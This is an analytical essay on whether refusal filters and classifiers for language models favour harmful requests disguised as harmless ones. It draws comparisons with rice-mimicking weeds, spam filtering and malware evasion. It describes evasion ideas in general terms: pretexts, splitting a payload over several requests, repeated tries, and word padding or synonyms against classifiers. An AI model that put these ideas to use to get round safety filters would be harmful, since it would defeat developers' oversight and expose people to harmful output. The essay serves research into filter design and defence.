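# Do refusal filters select for harmful instructions disguised as harmless ones?

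## What it means for a filter to select for disguise

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. A model that can explain how vaccines work can often also help with a phishing email or malware, so the companies that release these models try to block harmful requests. They train the model to decline them, and they run separate programs that check what goes in and what comes out. Some people respond by making a harmful request look harmless. People disagree about how far blocking gets rid of such attacks and how far it just favours the ones that look innocent, and "favours" can mean several things here.

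### How models refuse, and how people get around it

Developers teach a conversational model to refuse by training it further on harmful requests paired with refusals. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the model learns cues in the wording that go with refusals in these examples, including harmless phrases that happened to occur in harmful requests. This leads to over-refusal, where the model blocks a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. One would expect the model to make the opposite mistake too, answering a harmful request that lacks the usual cues, although Xue and colleagues set out to explain only over-refusal.

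Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three small open models to compare three ways of training refusals: imitating refusals, imitating refusals together with the reasoning behind them, and learning from preferences between answers. The choice of method changed how the models computed refusals internally. No single method spread refusals over many components, preserved the model's general ability and also made refusals easy to correct with small edits. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating any of the three as a solved defence.

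A classifier is a separate model, often a much smaller one, that only scores text as harmful or harmless. An input classifier scores the request before the main model receives it, and an output classifier scores the answer before the user sees it. A high score does not always lead to a block. In the design of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly released input classifier, the company running the service chooses what happens next. It may pass the request to a larger model, ask the user for clarification, log the request or send it to a human reviewer. The number of flagged requests may therefore be higher than the number blocked.

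The main attraction of a separate classifier is that it can be updated quickly. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, and Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that its refusals are often months behind the newest attacks, whereas they could retrain their own detector every week. Companies can also stack these defences. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a chain in which one filter checks the request, the model answers, and another filter checks the answer. By their definition, an attack succeeds only if it passes both filters and the answer still serves the harmful goal. From here on, "filter" means any of these layers, including refusal training, because they all do the same thing from the attacker's side.

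A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. Developers train against the jailbreaks they know, and attackers look for new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes this contest and finds that the success rate of attacks has been falling but remains relatively high.

A jailbreak combines a payload, the harmful thing the attacker wants, with a disguise, which is whatever makes the payload look harmless to a filter. Piet and colleagues similarly split a malicious prompt into an "exploit" and a payload joined together, so an attacker can reuse one exploit with many payloads. A request with a payload but no disguise is a plain request. Some disguises are harder to separate from the payload because both are in the same sentences. When someone phones a bank and pretends to be the account holder, for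 example, the payload is the money and the disguise is a pretext, a false claim about who is asking or why. An attacker can also spread a payload over several innocent-looking requests, so that no single prompt contains it.

### Four things that can happen when a filter blocks people

Suppose a company tightens its filter, and a month later nearly every harmful answer in its logs went to someone with a well-disguised request. This could well be sorting, in which blocking alone changes the mix of successful requests. Nobody does anything differently, but the plain requests stop getting through while the disguised ones still do, so most of the successes are now disguised. The filter may also have changed what people do. Some may have reworded their requests because earlier ones failed (adaptation), while others may have given up (removal) or gone to a different model or tool (displacement).

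Evolutionary theorists have had to draw the same distinction. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, start from George Price's very general definition of selection. It compares a set of things before selection with a set after, where the frequency of each kind in the later set depends on how its properties fared in the environment. "Subset selection" only removes members. If a wolverine kills the slowest reindeer in a herd, the herd's average speed rises although no reindeer runs any faster. In "generative selection", the survivors also leave offspring that are imperfect copies, so new variants appear. Subset selection uses up variation and eventually stops, while generative selection can go on indefinitely.

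Sorting by a filter is subset selection. It can only thin out the requests that people were already sending, so it can never produce more disguised successes than there would have been with no filter. Adaptation can, and in that respect it is closer to generative selection, with the difference that people do the varying on purpose. (In Hodgson and Knudsen's account neither kind of selection rules out choice.)

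Biologists use "sorting" more loosely than "selection". In *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, Vrba and Gould (1986) use "sorting" only to describe who did better, and treat selection as one of its possible causes. Hodgson and Knudsen add that survival rates alone can mislead badly, since they may reflect migration instead of selection. The equivalent of migration for attackers is displacement, meaning that they go elsewhere.

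The philosopher Elliott Sober uses a toy to illustrate what a filter selects for. Luque (2016) describes it in *From Toys to Games*. The toy has several shelves with holes that get narrower towards the bottom, so when it is shaken, only the smallest balls reach the lowest shelf. The smallest balls are also the green ones, so there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because size is what let them through. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) gives the exact condition, which is that there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes greater reproductive success in that population.

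If getting a harmful answer takes the place of reproductive success, the claim that filters select for disguise means that disguise helps cause requests to get harmful answers. This could be false even if most successful requests are disguised. People who use a disguise may also tend to ask for milder things, and the mildness may get their requests through. The disguise would then accompany success without causing it. Sober's remedy is to vary one trait while holding the other fixed, as a biologist might ask how an animal would fare if its heart pumped blood silently, or thumped without pumping. For a filter, this means comparing pass rates for the same payload with and without the disguise. Laboratory tests of jailbreaks are often built this way, but logs of real use are not, so the risk of mistaking an accompanying trait for the cause is much larger with logs.

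Luque thinks the sieve is a poor picture of selection in general, and one of his objections also applies to refusal filters. If a few healthy birds arrive on an island with plenty of food, and one pair digests its food twice as fast and so has more time to breed, that pair's descendants will become the majority even though no bird dies early. Similarly, a disguise that people copy from one another can become more common while plain requests keep arriving in the same numbers. A growing share of disguised requests therefore doesn't prove that attackers who ask plainly have gone.

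### The arithmetic

Let *s* be the share of attempts that come in disguise, *d* the pass rate of disguised requests and *p* the pass rate of plain ones. To pass means to obtain a harmful answer, having got by every filter on the way. (Some published "pass rates" measure less than this. Xin and colleagues use the term for attempts that no classifier flagged, whatever the model then did with them. One attack in their tests slipped past OpenAI's moderation classifier 27% of the time on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, from which it obtained essentially no harmful answers.)

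Out of *N* attempts, *N·s·d* disguised requests succeed and *N·(1−s)·p* plain ones do. The disguised share of successes is therefore

s' = s·d / (s·d + (1−s)·p)

Dividing the disguised successes by the plain ones gives a form that is easier to think with:

s' / (1−s') = [s / (1−s)] · (d / p)

The filter multiplies the odds of disguise by *d/p*, the ratio of the pass rate for disguised instructions to the pass rate for plain ones. The pass rates affect the mix only through this ratio, but the number of successes, *N·(s·d + (1−s)·p)*, depends on how high they are. Halving both rates halves the number of successes and leaves the mix unchanged. Lowering *p* alone reduces the number of successes but raises the disguised share, so a filter can select for disguise and still reduce harm.

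Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people each make one attempt. Of these, 900 send plain requests, of which 1% pass, and 100 send disguised ones, of which 40% pass. Nine plain requests and 40 disguised ones succeed, so disguised requests make up 10% of attempts but 82% of successes. Without a filter, all 1,000 would have succeeded. The filter stopped 95% of the attempts, and the remaining successes look like the work of specialists even though no attacker changed their request.

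Now let half of the plain senders react. The table varies only what those 450 people do.

| What the 450 people do | Attempts on this model | Disguised share of attempts | Successes on this model | Disguised share of successes | Successes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, nobody reacts | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% | 0 |
| Nothing (sorting only) | 1,000 | 10% | 49 | 82% | 0 |
| Give up (removal) | 550 | 18% | about 45 | 90% | 0 |
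| Move to an unfiltered model (displacement) | 550 | 18% | about 45 | 90% | 450 |
| Adopt disguise (adaptation) | 1,000 | 55% | about 225 | 98% | 0 |

Adaptation by attackers more than quadruples the successes, from 49 to about 225. That is still far below 1,000, and even if every attacker used a disguise, the total would be 400 (40% of 1,000). As long as the number of attempts stays fixed, a filter cannot raise the number of successes on the model it protects. An argument that filtering does more harm than good needs a further premise, such as that attackers try more often or that disguised attacks do more damage once they get through.

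A disguise can also make the model's reply vaguer or less complete, and this loss is the capability cost. If a disguised answer is worth half a plain one, the 225 successes under adaptation are worth about 115 plain ones, and the 49 under sorting are worth 29. The factor of one half is invented, like the other numbers in this example, but there is some evidence that the loss is real. Xin and colleagues report that some of the more advanced attacks in their tests evaded detection but performed worse overall.

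The example leaves out repeated tries, which weaken the filter. If each try has probability *q* of passing and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1−q)^K. At 40% a try, five tries give a 92% chance. If all 1,000 people used a disguise and tried up to five times, about 920 would get an answer, and most of the filter's benefit would be gone. Real tries are not independent, and a company can ban an account after the third one. But a filter's pass rate per attempt may still be a poor guide to the share of determined people it stops.

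### Telling the four effects apart

The table shows the problem with looking only at successful attempts. The disguised share is 82%, 90%, 90% and 98% in the four filtered cases, and any of these could be cited as evidence that the filter makes disguise more common. Yet the total number of successes ranges from about 45 to about 495. The problem gets worse if the filter improves. Suppose nobody reacts and the company cuts the pass rate of plain requests from 1% to 0.1%. About 41 attempts then succeed, and 98% of them are disguised. That is the same share as under adaptation, but with less than a fifth as many successes.

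Counts of attempts distinguish sorting from adaptation much better, provided that someone also classifies the failed attempts. Sorting leaves the number of disguised attempts at 100, while adaptation raises it to 550. The disguised share of attempts is not enough, because removal and displacement raise it from 10% to 18% just by reducing the number of undisguised attempts. A useful comparison needs absolute numbers from before and after a change in the filter, along with some measure of how useful the answers were.

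Even before-and-after counts need a comparison group. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The attackers had never encountered the detector, so they could not have been reacting to it; the jailbreaks people used were changing anyway. A company that saw the same rise after launching a filter might well conclude that attackers were adapting to it, and would need figures from a similar service with an unchanged filter to check.

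Xin and colleagues report a result that is weak evidence for sorting. Two of the models they tested, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were comparatively hard to jailbreak, and they write that the attacks that succeeded on these models tended to be stealthier and to get past classifiers more often. The formula predicts this for a strict filter, but adaptation could also explain it. Several of the attacks were automated searches that refine a prompt over repeated tries, so a harder model would also have led to more rewriting. The published pass rates also cover all attempts on those models, including the failures.

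The pass rates *d* and *p* are hard to measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the attack success rate, which should be the share of harmful attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Published figures usually give the share of goals, meaning harmful requests on the attacker's list, for which at least one of several tries works. The paper analyses one comparison that credited a new method with 89% and an older one with 31%, although the new method had 392 tries per goal and the older one had a single try. In the paper's own experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, plain requests repeated 50 times succeeded at least once for 83% of goals, close to the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But a test that gives disguised requests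 50 tries and plain ones a single try will appear to show selection for disguise even if there is none.

Other errors hide the effect. Test sets contain requests that are not really harmful, and an answer to one of those inflates the plain pass rate. Of ten supposedly forbidden political requests in one widely used set, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of the policy in question, seven borderline and two no violation at all. The judge that decides what counts as a harmful answer, often another language model, makes mistakes as well. If it recognises a share TPR of the truly harmful answers, and wrongly marks a share FPR of the others, then a true success rate α shows up on average as

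TPR·α + FPR·(1−α)

When α is tiny, the second term can outweigh the first. In the invented example, a judge that catches every harmful answer and mislabels only 2% of the rest would raise the measured plain pass rate from 1% to 3%, barely change the disguised rate, and lower the disguised share of apparent successes from 82% to 61%. The share rises again if the judge errs more often on disguised attacks than on plain ones, which can happen because some disguises confuse the model into rambling answers that the judge mistakes for compliance.

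The people who leave are the hardest to count. Removal and displacement produce identical figures in one company's data, even though they differ by 450 successes. Only records from other services, or from the attackers themselves, could show which one happened.

Criminologists have studied this problem for longer. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed more than 100 evaluations of projects meant to make particular crimes harder to commit. According to a summary from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, evaluators who looked for displacement found it in 26% of instances, and in 27% they found the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the project's target. Changes of method, which would count as adaptation here, appeared in 22%. These figures are evidence against the common assumption that blocked offenders always go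 somewhere else, though they count instances in which any displacement appeared rather than offenders who moved. The rate for AI models could be much higher, because a person refused by one chatbot can open another in a few seconds, while a burglar who changes neighbourhood has to learn new streets.

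## Weeds and spam: earlier cases of selection by a filter

Rice farmers who weed by hand pull up what looks like a weed and leave what looks like rice, so a weed that resembles rice is more likely to survive and set seed. If its offspring inherit the resemblance, the field slowly fills with weeds that are hard to spot. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov. Plants cannot plan, so this kind of disguise can arise without an attacker planning it. Email spam, by contrast, has people on both sides, and researchers have compared many years of messages with the filters of the time.

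### Barnyard grass

Barnyard grass (*Echinochloa crus-galli*) is a common weed in rice paddies, and in some populations its seedlings mimic rice. *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2019) compared the form and genome sequences of mimics and non-mimics from the Yangtze River basin. The mimics had a small tiller angle, which means that their side shoots (tillers) grew nearly upright, as they do in cultivated rice, instead of sprawling.

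Ye and colleagues also estimated from the genomes that the mimics evolved from non-mimics as recently as 1,000 years ago. The mimics went through a bottleneck, a period in which only a few plants left descendants. The team found signs of selection in regions containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's architecture, including *LAZY1*, a key gene for tiller angle.

The evidence that weeding caused this is good but indirect. *Hiding in plain sight*, a summary by Washington University in St. Louis, whose biologists took part in the study, lists continuous hand weeding among several farming practices that helped the grass. In Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019), the crop scientist and study co-author Fan Longjiang calls the process "unintentional selection similar to domestication". But a genome can only show that some variants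 left more descendants than others, not what killed the rest. Upright growth might also help a weed reach the light in dense rice, and a bottleneck alone can produce some of the same statistical signs as selection, because both remove variation. The best argument for weeding is that the signs appear in genes for a trait that a weeder can see. A direct test would be to weed some plots and not others for many generations.

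If weeding was the cause, this is selection in Sober's strict sense, because looking like rice made a plant more likely to reproduce. A single weeding only sorts the plants, but the survivors pass on their shape with small variations, and the farmer weeds again the next year.

Even a very leaky filter can have a large effect over many generations. Suppose that rice-like plants survive weeding just 1% more often than the others, and that offspring look exactly like their parents. The ratio of rice-like plants to others then grows by 1% each generation. Barnyard grass is an annual, so 1,000 years is about 1,000 generations, enough for the ratio to grow roughly 21,000-fold. A form that started as one plant in 10,000 would end up as about two thirds of the population.

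Filtering favours disguise only if the filter selects by appearance. Modern farmers often use herbicides, which kill plants regardless of what they look like. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, a survey of 737 barnyard grasses and millets from 16 rice-producing countries, found several mutations that make plants resistant by changing the molecule a herbicide targets. Plants with these mutations can survive herbicides without looking like rice.

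### Which spam techniques died out

Spammers have been trying to get past filters since the 1990s. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, contains hundreds of tests, each for one habit of spammers, such as misspelling a drug name. Each test has a score, and the program marks a message as spam if the scores of the tests it matches add up to a threshold, usually 5, or more.

Calton Pu and Steve Webb used these tests to follow the history of spam. For *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), they ran one version of SpamAssassin on about 39,000 messages a month, collected by the SpamArchive project over about three years, and tracked how much of each month's spam each test matched. They called a technique extinct if its share fell to zero or nearly zero, and co-existing if it held steady through the end of the period. The rest were "complex", meaning they fluctuated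 or mixed the other patterns. Irwin and Friedman report in *Spam Construction Trends* that 236 of the 495 tests showed extinction, 64 co-existence and 195 a complex trend.

Irwin and Friedman repeated the exercise on 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51% of the techniques as extinct, 31% as co-existing and 18% as complex. The extinct share is close to Pu and Webb's 48%, but this is weak confirmation. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which count a technique as extinct even if it never appeared. About 40% of the messages they studied had also already got past another filter.

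Spam techniques can die out for reasons unrelated to filters, so Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, also studied how the filter changed. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages from 1998 to 2010. The messages came from spam traps, which are addresses set up to attract spam. A trap records what spammers send whether or not it would have reached an inbox, so any change in the mix must come from the spammers.

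For five of the six releases, the newly added rules matched less and less spam after the release date. The sixth was too recent to judge. Some techniques almost disappeared, while others spread after the filter began to detect them. The table gives a few of the largest changes reported by Guerra and colleagues.

| What the rule detects | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
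| Invalid message identifier imitating Microsoft Outlook | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a name typical of a home connection | 1% | 7% |
| Sending computer gives a name made of four numbers | 2% | 9% |

Guerra and colleagues attribute the declines to spammers dropping tactics once filters caught them. That probably explains part of the decline, but developers write filter rules for techniques that are common at the time, and a technique picked at its peak will tend to decline anyway. The detector that Piet and colleagues left without updates also got worse, even though no attacker had ever encountered it.

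One example also has a timing problem. Spammers used HTML, the formatting code of web pages, to break up suspicious words, and this became much less common after the end of 2003. Pu and Webb credited filters. Guerra and colleagues agree, because SpamAssassin first included the relevant rules in its 2004 release. But that release came out in June, about half a year after the decline began, so it can't have started the decline, though other filters may have acted sooner.

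### Why so much detectable spam survived

Spam that a filter could recognise remained common, although it should have become rare if filters simply selected for disguise. Guerra and colleagues also grouped messages by which of the six releases caught them. One group, which they call "classical" spam, was fairly easy for every release to catch, and the two newest caught about 97% of it. Another group had slipped past the early releases, but the two newest caught at least 99% of it. At the end of the period, the first group still made up about 20% of spam and the second almost half, so nearly 70% of spam was of kinds that the current filter almost always recognised.

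Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers kept using old techniques because they relied on old bulk-mail software or still believed the techniques worked. They may have been right, because sending one more message costs next to nothing and not every mailbox has an up-to-date filter. A message that fails 99 times in 100 can still make money if the sender has a million addresses.

Techniques that the filter detects can also survive under the scoring system, because a single match usually adds fewer points than the threshold. A spammer can keep using such a technique if the rest of the message scores low enough.

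Some spamming techniques may also be harder to give up than others. Of the ten techniques that Guerra and colleagues list as persisting, five concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the mail server. All ten that they list as dying out are things the spammer's software writes into the message, such as an invalid date, which a programmer can correct in minutes. Over this period spammers moved to networks of hijacked computers, many of them presumably in people's homes, and messages sent that way would tend to carry the names of home connections. If so, these techniques spread along with the networks, and detection did too little to stop them.

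Another group of messages, 11% of the collection, mostly got past every release. Even the best of the six filters caught only a third of them. Most of these messages date from before 2002, when the earliest of the six filters appeared, so most of their senders can't have been reacting to any of them. Guerra and colleagues suspect that older filters had nearly eliminated this kind of spam, after which nobody bothered to keep rules for it.

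Some disguises are meant to fool the recipient rather than a filter. In its report on spam in 2006, the security company Kaspersky describes messages disguised as personal letters so that the recipient would read them carefully and then do what the spammer wanted. Such a disguise could spread even without filters.

The spam record therefore supports adaptation for some techniques, mostly ones that look cheap to change, and tells against it as a general rule.

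### The game between spammer and filter

A spammer who can change a message has to decide whether the change is worth the trouble. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked this out for naive Bayes, the standard kind of spam filter at the time. It gives each word a score based on how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail:

score(word) = ln [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

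The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The attacker looks for the changes that bring the total down to the threshold or below with the smallest loss to the attacker. If that loss is smaller than the benefit of getting the message through, the attacker makes the changes. Otherwise, the attacker sends the message as it is.

Suppose that getting through is worth 20 and that adding an innocent word costs 1 and lowers the score by 0.5. A message with a gap of 6 needs 12 extra words, so the disguise pays. A message with a gap of 12 would need 24, which is more than the message is worth. Dalvi and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which disguise never pays if

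(largest score reduction per unit of cost) < gap / (value of getting through)

In the example the left side is 0.5. The right side is 0.3 for the first message and 0.6 for the second.

The filter's designer can then anticipate how the attacker will adapt. For each incoming message, the improved filter finds the spam messages that the attacker would have turned into exactly this one, adds up their probabilities, and compares the sum with the probability that a legitimate sender wrote it. This works because an attacker who changes each message as little as possible is predictable. The disguised messages score just below the old threshold and tend to use the same few innocent words.

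Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the undisguised spam messages, and all 481 when the attacker could add as many as 20 words. The improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

In this small test, replacing words with synonyms worked better than padding against the improved filter. It fooled the ordinary filter less often than padding did, with 408 misses, but the improved filter still missed 164 of the reworded messages. Padding leaves the original spam in place and adds something conspicuous, whereas rewording changes the suspicious part.

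The near-perfect recovery from padding depends on the generous assumption that the defender knows the attacker's costs, options and method. Dalvi and colleagues accept that in practice each side could only make a rough guess. They also assume that the attacker knows the filter exactly, which Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call unrealistic. But the defender's position doesn't look much better without that assumption, because Lowd and Meek give efficient methods for learning enough about some common types of filter to construct an attack, and demonstrate them on spam data.

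Dalvi and colleagues also ran repeated rounds of the word-adding version of the game, and the two sides never settled. The attacker padded spam with the most innocent words, so those words became common in spam and the filter stopped treating them as innocent. The attacker then dropped them, which made them innocent again and worth using in the next round. Real spam shows a hint of the same cycle. Guerra and colleagues found that in 2010 more spam matched the 2007 rules best, and suggest that spammers were returning to tactics that the newest release no longer detected well.

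### When disguise pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a more general game in which the people being judged may be honest. One player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other sees the rule and can change how they appear, but doing so reduces their payoff. Acceptance adds 1 to the payoff and rejection subtracts 1, so a rejected person will change to get accepted only if the change reduces their payoff by less than 2.

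They give the example of a school that admits pupils from homes with many books because such pupils tend to do well. Parents can then buy books and leave them unread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants families who originally had at least 100 books, that admission is worth 2 to a family, and that a book costs 0.04 on the same scale. If the school sets the bar at 100, any family with more than 50 books will buy enough to get in. If it sets the bar at 149, a family with 99 books would have to spend exactly 2 and doesn't, while a family with 100 would spend 1.96 and does. The school then makes no mistakes, but every family with between 100 and 148 books has to buy more to get in, even though it already had enough to qualify. A stricter refusal filter has a similar effect on people with legitimate but borderline requests, who must reword them, explain themselves or put up with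 being refused.

The main result of Hardt and colleagues is that such a rule can be learned efficiently from examples if costs are "separable". This means that the cost of turning *x* into *y* has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

where one number depends only on the starting point and the other only on the destination. For costs in general, they prove that no efficient method can come close to the best possible rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because they imply that for any two inputs, at least one can be turned into the other for free. That fits the books badly only if one worries about parents selling them, but it's harder to believe of two different ways of writing a message.

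*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports an experiment on spam data in which a classifier that took no account of gaming was 81% accurate when nobody gamed it and about 54% accurate when people did. Guessing would have scored 50%. The paper's own method, which allows for gaming during training, came close on several datasets to the accuracy that an ordinary classifier reached without gaming.

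These models treat the filter as a fixed rule that the attacker can see. For a refusal filter it is more natural to work with pass rates. Take *d* and *p* as before, the pass rates of disguised and plain requests. Let *V* be the value of a full answer to the attacker, *C* the cost of the disguise and *k* the capability cost, as a share of the answer's value. A disguised attempt is then worth (1−k)·d·V − C on average, and a plain one p·V, so disguise pays if

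V · [(1−k)·d − p] > C

With the earlier invented figures (*d* = 40%, *p* = 1%, *k* = one half), the bracket is 0.19, and disguise is worthwhile for anyone who values the answer at more than about five times the effort of disguising the request. If the filter let 25% of plain requests through, the bracket would be negative and nobody would have a reason to disguise a request. The incentive is therefore greatest when a filter lets through few plain requests and many disguised ones.

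If the company improves the filter until only 4% of disguised requests and 0.1% of plain ones pass, the ratio *d/p* is still 40, so sorting produces the same share of disguised requests among the successes. But the bracket falls to 0.019, a tenth of what it was, and an attacker must now value the answer at more than 50 times the cost. Because sorting depends on the ratio of the pass rates and the incentive to adapt depends on something closer to their difference, a filter can give far fewer people a reason to disguise their attacks without changing the mix of successful ones.

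A designer can also make disguise harder directly. Hardt and colleagues point out that a spammer whose message links to malware can't easily remove the link, because the message would lose its purpose. A filter that looks for the link is testing for the payload, which the attacker has to keep in some form. A filter can also treat the disguise itself as evidence. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes filters that strip out the stray punctuation and fake formatting that spammers use to break up words, and then count these against the message. Treating disguise as evidence works less well when honest people write the same thing, such as a sentence about their job.

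### Where attackers differ from weeds

Barnyard grass evolved its disguise through a series of living plants, each of which had to survive and reproduce. A partial disguise that made a plant easier to spot would not have been passed on. A spammer can change ten things at once and discard the failures, losing little. Because SpamAssassin is open source, a spammer could even run it at home and revise a message until it passed, without sending anything. This is one reason spam techniques could appear and disappear within a year or two, while the grass's disguise evolved over centuries.

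Attackers' foresight has limits, though. For years, senders of classical spam kept using messages that filters recognised, which a model where every attacker makes the best response would not predict. A filter more likely faces a mixture of people who adapt quickly, late or never.

Copying matters at least as much as foresight. A weed passes its shape to its own descendants, whereas a spammer can learn a trick from a stranger or buy software that includes it. This changes the calculation above, because inventing a disguise costs far more than copying one. With a bracket of 0.19, a disguise that costs 1,000 to develop is worth developing only for someone who values the answer at more than about 5,300. If copying it costs 1, it is worth copying for anyone who values the answer at more than about 5.

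## Malware and antivirus software since 1990

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, sometimes in altered form. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), a few years before the first antivirus products went on sale, Fred Cohen predicted that harder-to-detect viruses would be more likely to survive. Cohen, one of the first people to experiment with viruses, compared the contest between viruses and defences to biological evolution and thought the outcome unclear in all but the simplest cases.

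The history of malware, meaning harmful software of any kind, partly supports the prediction. Antivirus companies also came to rely less on what a program looks like and more on what it does, a change that hardly appears in the spam record. This made malware harder to disguise and required different methods of disguise.

### Viruses that changed their appearance

The most popular early antivirus programs were scanners, which search each file for signatures. A signature is a sequence of code that occurs in every copy of a known virus and probably in no legitimate program. In *Possible Virus Attacks Against Integrity Programs and How to Prevent Them*, the Bulgarian antivirus researcher Bontchev (1992) counted about 1,600 existing viruses and up to 100 new ones a month. Bontchev thought one could argue that scanners were partly responsible for this variety. Changing a virus enough to avoid a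 particular scanner was so easy that many would-be virus writers did it, and the disguised virus still did exactly what the original had done.

Signatures only work if some part of the virus stays the same. In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote 1260, a virus that encrypted its own code and also varied the short routine that decrypted it. Researchers call such viruses polymorphic, because each copy looks different. To catch one, an antivirus company had to work out how that virus varied, which took far longer than picking a signature. A virus writer known as Dark Avenger then released a tool for making polymorphic viruses. As with bulk-mail software, others could use it without doing the difficult work themselves. According to Bontchev, very few scanners could reliably detect the resulting viruses.

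Antivirus companies responded with emulation. The antivirus program briefly runs a suspicious file in a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and waits for it to decrypt itself. The decrypted copies of a polymorphic virus were usually the same, so signatures worked again.

Metamorphic viruses got round this by rewriting their own code each time they spread, so no part of it stayed constant for scanners to find. One of them, Simile, appeared in March 2002. About 90% of its code dealt with the rewriting, whereas early disguises had been small edits that a beginner could make. Simile also tried to avoid infecting files that antivirus researchers had set out as bait.

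Yet few of the viruses that spread in the early years needed anything so elaborate. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports on six years of virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had turned up in a real incident. Ten viruses caused over two thirds of the incidents in the most recent year, and even older antivirus programs could detect all the common ones. Viruses could still spread among the many computers with no antivirus software, just as old-fashioned spam could still reach mailboxes without a current filter. The number of new variants was therefore a poor guide to how much damage viruses were doing.

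### Packed programs and false alarms

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it when it runs. Malware writers use packers to hide code from scanners, and honest companies use them to protect their software from copying. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reported on files that a security company had collected from customers over about three years. At least 75% of the malicious files were packed, but so were up to 50% of the harmless ones. An earlier study by Rahbarinia and colleagues, cited in that paper, found a smaller gap among programs downloaded from the web in 2014, with 58% of malicious programs and 54% of harmless ones packed.

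Learning that a file is packed multiplies the odds that it is malicious by 1.5 at the first pair of rates, but by only about 1.07 at the second, where packing is almost no evidence of malware.

Many antivirus products nevertheless treated packing as strong evidence of malware. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 ordinary programs from a new installation of Windows 10, packed them with a commercial packer and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products at once. More than ten products flagged 564 of the 613 as malicious. The team also looked at six products that used machine learning and judged a file without running it, and at least five of the six flagged 553 of the programs.

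The team's own experiments show how a classifier can learn this mistake. A classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs flagged many harmless programs that were packed. In another test, the malware and the harmless programs in the training data were packed with different packers. The classifier learned to recognise the packers and ignored whether the program inside was harmful.

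Training the classifier on harmless and malicious programs from the same packers helped. It then made fairly few errors, because most packers leave some traces of the original program. But those traces did not carry over well to new packers. For three packers that Aghakhani and colleagues left out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged between 44% and 83% of harmless programs. A classifier trained on all the packers in the laboratory collection missed 42% of real-world packed malware. With a packer that encrypted the whole program, the classifier could not tell harmful programs from harmless ones at all.

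These false alarms are the antivirus equivalent of over-refusal, and their cause resembles the one Xue and colleagues found in language models. They also show the limits of treating a disguise as evidence, as some spam filters did.

Such errors can also spread from one classifier to the next. Researchers often label their training data with the verdicts of existing antivirus products, so a new classifier may learn the old products' bias against packed programs.

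### A search that beat two classifiers

High accuracy on a fixed collection of malware is weak evidence that a classifier will do well against someone trying to fool it. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, tested this on PDFrate and Hidost, two classifiers that detect malicious PDFs by examining the file's structure. They used an automated search, loosely modelled on evolution, to alter 500 malicious documents. For every document, the search found versions that passed as harmless with each classifier.

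Random changes often break malware, so Xu and colleagues checked whether the altered documents still worked. They opened each one in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, with no internet access, and compared the network addresses it tried to contact with those of the original. A document that evaded the classifier counted as a success only if it still showed the original's malicious network behaviour. The successful disguises therefore took away little or none of the malware's capability, at least in the one kind of behaviour the team checked.

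| | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious documents recognised before the search, out of 1,384 | 1,378 | 502 |
| Documents with a working version that evaded the classifier, out of 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Average search time per document on one desktop PC | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Documents whose evasive versions also fooled the other classifier | 2 | 388 |

Hidost's developers designed it to resist evasion. In their own test, the strongest attack they could think of raised the number of malicious documents Hidost missed from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. The increase turned out to be small more because the attack was weak than because Hidost was robust.

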